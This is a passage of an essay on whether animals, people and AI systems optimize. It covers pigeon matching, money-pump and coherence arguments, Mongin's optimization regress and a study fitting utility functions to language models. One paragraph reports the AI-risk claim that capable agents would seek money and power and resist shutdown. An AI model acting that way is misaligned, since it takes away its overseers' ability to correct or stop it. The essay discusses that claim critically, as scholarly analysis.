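The real pigeons followed this course. Two of them began a new condition by spending a quarter of their time or less at the first source, close to the best possible allocation. Over several weeks of daily sessions they drifted towards matching, which reduced their food by more than a third. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons got less food than they would have by choosing at random.

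People do something similar. Herrnstein and two colleagues paid 17 volunteers a few cents for each press of either of two keys. The wait for the next trial was two seconds shorter after pressing key 1 than after pressing key 2, but each press of key 1 also added 0.4 seconds to the wait on that trial and each of the next nine, or four seconds in total. The best strategy was therefore never to press key 1, yet all but one of the volunteers pressed it most of the time.

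Defenders of maximization looked for benefits other than food that the animals might be maximizing. In *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, Green, Rachlin and Hanson pointed out that pigeons may value leisure. In the standard experiments, one option rewards pecking and the other mainly rewards waiting, so a bird that seems to lose food may be giving it up for rest. The objection is reasonable and testable, but it has less force against Heyman and Herrnstein's experiment, where both options provided food on time-based schedules.

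A later proof explains how an animal can come so close to maximizing and still miss. If a pigeon spends a share $a$ of its time at the first source, and the two sources pay $r_1$ and $r_2$ per unit of time spent there, its total is $T = a r_1 + (1-a) r_2$. At a maximum inside the range,

$$\frac{dT}{da} = r_1 - r_2 + a\frac{dr_1}{da} + (1-a)\frac{dr_2}{da} = 0.$$

The last two terms describe how the pigeon's choices change the reward from each source. Without them, the equation becomes $r_1 = r_2$, which is the matching law. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved more generally that any procedure that reaches the condition for maximum average reward while ignoring how past choices affect the available rewards leads to matching.

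Sometimes the omission does no harm. *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes that matching gives the highest overall rate of food if both clocks run all the time. A psychologist who tested pigeons only with that arrangement could easily conclude that they maximize. Varying the environment shows that they follow a simpler rule, which reaches the maximum under some conditions and misses it under others. Here the process explanation that Schoemaker asked for not only completes the optimality principle but also predicts where it fails.

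The failures also differ between species. Pigeons and starlings strongly prefer an option that gives food 20% of the time, with a signal announcing whether food is coming, to one that gives food 50% of the time without an informative signal. According to *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, most studies with these odds find that rats prefer the second option. Natural selection has shaped all three animals, so we cannot predict from selection alone which of them will choose well.

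### Schoemaker's reply

In his 2003 reply to Gaertner, Schoemaker recalled that his 1991 response, "The strategy of optimality revisited", took up the economist's view of people as utility maximizers. He still thought that simple models of this kind gave clear predictions about people and organizations. He added that psychologists who reject the economists' assumptions use optimality arguments in their own descriptive models, such as prospect theory.

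In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, people choose the option with the highest score. But the score gives losses more weight than equal gains and distorts probabilities, so the top-scoring option may be a bad one by the chooser's own standards. The example shows that maximization is a convenient form for a theory of choice, but it gives little support to the claim that people choose well. Lea or Mazur could have used it to illustrate how loosely the word "maximization" can be applied.

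Schoemaker conceded more about biology. He noted the criticism that survival of the fittest explains too easily in hindsight and predicts too little, and he allowed that narrower principles based on causal mechanisms may do better on both counts. He thought they might also spark the imagination less, and suggested that this could be the fundamental trade-off in judging scientific explanations. Anderson's memory research suggests that scientists don't always have to choose, since he began with a broad assumption and used it to find specific mechanisms, much as a positive heuristic should work.

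The journal had returned to the subject in 1993 with Keren's "Optimality as an epistemological organizing principle" and "Optimality and Aristotle's concept of final cause" by Howard Rachlin, who had co-written the leisure objection. In Aristotle, a final cause is the end for which something happens.

### Optimal perception and what the word means

The same dispute arose again over perception, where many researchers had described human judgments as optimal. Rahnev and Denison reviewed the contrary evidence in 2018 and sorted it into eight classes, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, misplaced confidence and incorrect weighting of different sources of information. They urged other researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed observer models that work across many tasks.

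People often misjudge how much evidence to require before they report a faint signal. If the signal is present on 80% of trials and raises the average sensation by one standard deviation, an ideal observer would say "yes" on rather weak evidence, because the signal is so common, and would be correct 81.4% of the time. People tend to adjust in the right direction but too little. An observer who adjusts by half the ideal amount is correct 79.2% of the time, slightly less than the 80% achieved by always saying "yes". A researcher who looked only at accuracy might call this observer nearly optimal, since the score is only about two percentage points below the ideal, even though the observer's rule is clearly wrong.

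In their response to the commentaries, Rahnev and Denison attributed much of the disagreement to inconsistent use of the word "optimal". It can describe behaviour that is sensible for the environment, that optimality considerations alone fully predict, or that conforms to one specific model. It can also refer to an empirical strategy for studying behaviour. The half-adjusting observer is optimal in the first sense but doesn't conform to the ideal observer model. The empirical strategy is close to what Schoemaker meant by a heuristic, and it can be useful even when the behaviour isn't optimal. None of the four meanings quite covers Baron's use, since a standard for good decisions needn't describe or predict anyone's behaviour.

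Some researchers have since tried to include the mind's limits in their definition of the optimum. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, people make the best use of limited time, attention and skill. If researchers could add such limits freely, the limits would be as adjustable as Ann's tastes, because a suitable limit can make any mistake look optimal. In one study Anderson describes, he and two colleagues guarded against this by first measuring how precisely people moved in simple tasks. They then predicted differences in how these people played a fast-paced video game by assuming that each player chose as well as that precision allowed.

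## What the debate implies for arguments that coherent agents are optimizers

Decision theorists have a reason to expect maximization that doesn't depend on waves or natural selection. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences follow four rules of consistency chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some quantity. Writers on AI risk later used this result to predict how very capable machines will behave. Schoemaker's question applies to their predictions too, because a machine can choose as if maximizing something without containing any mechanism that maximizes.

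### The utility theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The four rules, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
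- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance $p$ of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, a numerical score for each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected score

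$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$.

Suppose Ben would rather spend Saturday hiking than watching a film, and would rather watch a film than sit at home. If he plans a hike and it rains, he will be stuck at home. If the chance of dry weather is 70%, he doesn't mind whether he plans the hike or the film. We can then set $u(\text{hike}) = 1$ and $u(\text{home}) = 0$, which makes $u(\text{film}) = 0.7$. A friend proposes a plan with a 40% chance of a hike, a 40% chance of a film and a 20% chance of staying at home. Its expected utility is $0.4 + 0.28 + 0 = 0.68$, which is less than 0.7, so if Ben obeys the axioms, he will turn it down and go to the film.

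### Losing money in a circle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof gives no reason to obey the axioms. The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump, a series of trades that each appeal to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It then has A again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

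Such preferences can arise naturally. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), the economist Philippe Mongin recounts a 1954 experiment in which 62 people chose between possible spouses who differed in intelligence, beauty and fortune. Seventeen had circular preferences. The experimenter attributed this to their always picking whoever was better on two of the three criteria, a sensible rule that can produce a cycle.

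An agent that looks ahead can escape the simple pump. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance, and its preferences are strong enough to outweigh a few dollars. It can foresee that if it holds B, it will pay for A. So once it holds C, it is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A, and it prefers C. It therefore pays $1 for C and stops, which leaves it better off by its own standards. In the original 1955 version, a job candidate pays $25 for each new choice of post. Mongin likewise concludes that the candidate would pay nothing if he thought one step ahead. But there are more elaborate pumps for agents that know every offer in advance, and in 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms.

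Violating independence can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $40 to a 90% chance of $50, but prefers an 18% chance of $50 to a 20% chance of $40. People often choose this way. The second pair of options is a 20% chance of getting the first pair, so independence requires the same choice in both. Now suppose the agent has a 20% chance of reaching the final round of a game, where a switch determines whether it gets the sure $40 or the gamble on $50. The switch starts at the $40. Before learning whether it will reach the final round, the agent pays a cent to move the switch to the gamble. If it reaches the final round, it pays another cent to move the switch back. Either way, it ends up with less money than if it had left the switch alone.

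### The argument about capable AI

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system can represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, compared the many results of this kind to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". A coherence argument adds to these results the premise that a sufficiently capable AI will not accept avoidable losses, and concludes that such an AI will choose as if maximizing expected utility.

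An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if no trader exploits it. If an AI agent that chooses a company's suppliers cycles through the same three 1,000 times a day, paying $1 for each switch, it wastes $3,000 a day. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace lists three ways such waste might disappear. The agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or, as in Friedman's argument about firms, more coherent agents may outcompete it.

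Many writers add that such an agent would be dangerous. They expect it to seek resources such as money and power, because these help with almost any aim, and to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve much after someone switches it off.

### The utility function and the mechanism

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, it establishes only what Sober called an extremum description, namely that the agent's choices have the highest expected utility of those available. Mongin makes a similar point about a related theorem for choices without risk, which shows that a consistent agent's preferences can be expressed as something to maximize. Economists usually take for granted the further claim that the agent does maximize it.

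*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

Two programs can play noughts and crosses perfectly in different ways. One examines every possible continuation and picks the best move, while the other looks up the move in a stored table. A utility function of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss fits both equally well. But only the first program is an optimizer by Hubinger's definition, and the difference matters if the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program will play well as soon as someone gives it the new rule, but the second needs a new table.

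A defender of the coherence argument can reply that tables work only for small games. Noughts and crosses has a few thousand positions, but an AI agent that runs a business will meet far more situations than anyone could list. It must work out what to do, and search is a good general method for that. This is a reasonable argument for expecting search in very capable agents, but it comes from computer science, not the utility theorem. It also isn't conclusive, because simple rules can cover many situations too. Herrnstein's pigeons followed a rule that gave them the most food on some schedules and much less on others.

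### Any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that describing an agent as a utility maximizer may not rule out any behavior. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the agent always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. The agent maximizes this function, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The agent that paid $3 to get A back also maximizes such a function, because the round trip may be what it wanted. As Grace notes, an airline hasn't pumped money out of a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

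This construction also made Ann's kettle optimal, and it has the flaw that Schoemaker found in economics. The theorem restricts what an agent may do only after someone has decided what counts as an outcome. Shah concluded that an agent can maximize some utility function without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense, the sense that makes people worry about AI.

One response is to rule out such functions from the start, as johnswentworth (2024) does in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* by considering agents that value only the state of the world at some final time. If such an agent values money and starts with A and $100, ending with A and $97 is a loss. But the theorem doesn't establish which agents are like this. That evidence has to come from how someone built or trained them. If a developer rewards an AI for the money in an account at the end of the month, training will tend to remove circular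 spending. The developer chose that measure before seeing the behaviour, which the economist did not do with Ann.

Grace offers another response, based on what happens inside the agent. Suppose an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the bot's actual motives are to get its user a good membership and to save money, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal.

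Grace expects such changes to produce a less wasteful version of the same agent. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. So pressure towards coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more likely even though no behaviour is strictly incoherent.

This is a good answer to Shah if the claim is about probabilities, but it assumes that the agent already has something like preferences. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make choices that violate the independence axiom.

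### Agents that cannot rank everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI cite. He found none showing that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern such strategies. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

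Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the agent has a preferential gap, meaning it doesn't rank the two at all.

A money pump for such an agent begins with an offer to swap the egg for the album. The agent has no objection, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap the album for the egg minus $1. The agent has no objection to this either, and if it accepts, it has lost a dollar. But it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus $1 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus $1 to the album.

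Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can reason backward from them. The result also affects the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Completeness is not an obvious requirement of rationality either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the decisiveness that completeness requires as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality".

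One critic replied in the comments that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and proved a small theorem of another kind. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one state of the world to another, and no circular series of moves has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from state 1 to state 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise the three prices would total more than zero, and a trader could collect that sum. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. The critic also acknowledged that the proof assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Another commenter thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible arguments for the same conclusion.

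Thornley's agent needs a memory, because whether it accepts the egg minus $1 depends on whether it has already turned down the egg. So no single ranking of eggs and albums predicts its choices, but Shah's function, which scores whole histories, still fits them. This is a problem for the coherence argument because an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function over ordinary outcomes such as eggs and albums. Every agent has a utility function over whole histories, so we learn nothing about an agent by knowing that it has one.

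### The cost of optimizing

The utility theorem also ignores the effort of choosing. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined someone betting on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox.

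Mongin set out a difficulty of this kind in his 2000 paper. He had first published the argument in 1984, and his 1991 commentary on Schoemaker was titled "The infinite regress of optimization". His example is a firm that chooses how much to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. Programmers charge the firm $50 for a rule that covers both cases and $20 for a rule that always gives the same output. If wages are low and producing 100 units earns $1,000, the full rule leaves the firm with $950, while the rule "always produce 100" leaves it with $980.

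So the firm should use the simpler rule. But choosing the right simple rule for each wage requires another calculation that costs money, and the firm could look for a cheaper way to do that too. Each calculation accounts for the previous one's cost but not its own. Mongin shows that if the best output depends on the wage, and rules with more possible decisions cost more at every level of calculation, then each level overturns the answer below it and the process never settles.

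Mongin considers an infinite regress harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level onward. But if the recommendation never settles, applying the principle of optimization to its own use undermines what the principle recommended. Mongin considers this a good reason to give up the principle in such cases, so an agent that optimizes may be irrational. He goes further than Simon, who argued that people could be rational without optimizing but still accepted optimizing as one way to be rational.

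Some defenders of optimization reply that every decision method faces the same regress. Mongin answers that a firm can optimize up to some level and then keep the answer. This process ends, but the firm is no longer optimizing at every level. Others say that people only behave as if they optimize. Mongin argues that the theorist must then specify the higher-level costs, and so faces the regress instead.

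Mongin calls this an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and it depends heavily on the assumed costs. If each further level costs a tenth as much as the one before, a firm that stops early may lose only a few cents. Even so, the cost of thinking weakens the premise that capable agents will not accept avoidable losses. An agent should not spend $10 on computing to find a cycle in its preferences that will cost it $3 once.

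In a note, Mongin says that Schoemaker's survey seems in the end to favour defending optimization by analogy with physics and biology. Mongin accepts that maximizing theories are simple, general and good at suggesting new ideas. These are reasons for scientists to use such theories, but they don't show that it is rational for an agent to optimize.

### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function fits the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which outcome it preferred in many pairs, and required it to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders to allow for any bias towards the first or second option.

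Since a model may answer differently on different occasions, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To work out how likely the model is to choose outcome 1 over outcome 2, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

The probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, $z$ is about 0.71 and the model chooses outcome 1 about 76% of the time.

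The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for coin flips. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. This is better evidence than a utility function invented after the fact, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and could have found a poor fit.

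It provides less evidence of completeness. A model that must answer A or B can't decline to rank two outcomes, so an even split between the answers could mean either indifference or a preferential gap. To distinguish them, the researchers could use Thornley's test, adding a dollar to one option and checking whether the split changes. There are also about 20.7 million triples among 500 outcomes, so even a cycle rate of 0.5% would mean more than 100,000 cycles. To exploit them, a trader would have to find them and the model would have to be willing to pay.

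Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs of a mechanism, and found that they could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the models contain information about how much they favour each outcome, but not that they search for the best one. In a separate test, the models gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities help predict the models' choices in a new setting, but a perfect maximizer of those utilities would have chosen that option every time.

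On one measure, larger models came closer to a well-known human inconsistency. When the researchers offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. The curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. An agent that reapplied this curve each month could reverse its preference, as people did when Herrnstein asked them to choose between $100 and $115.
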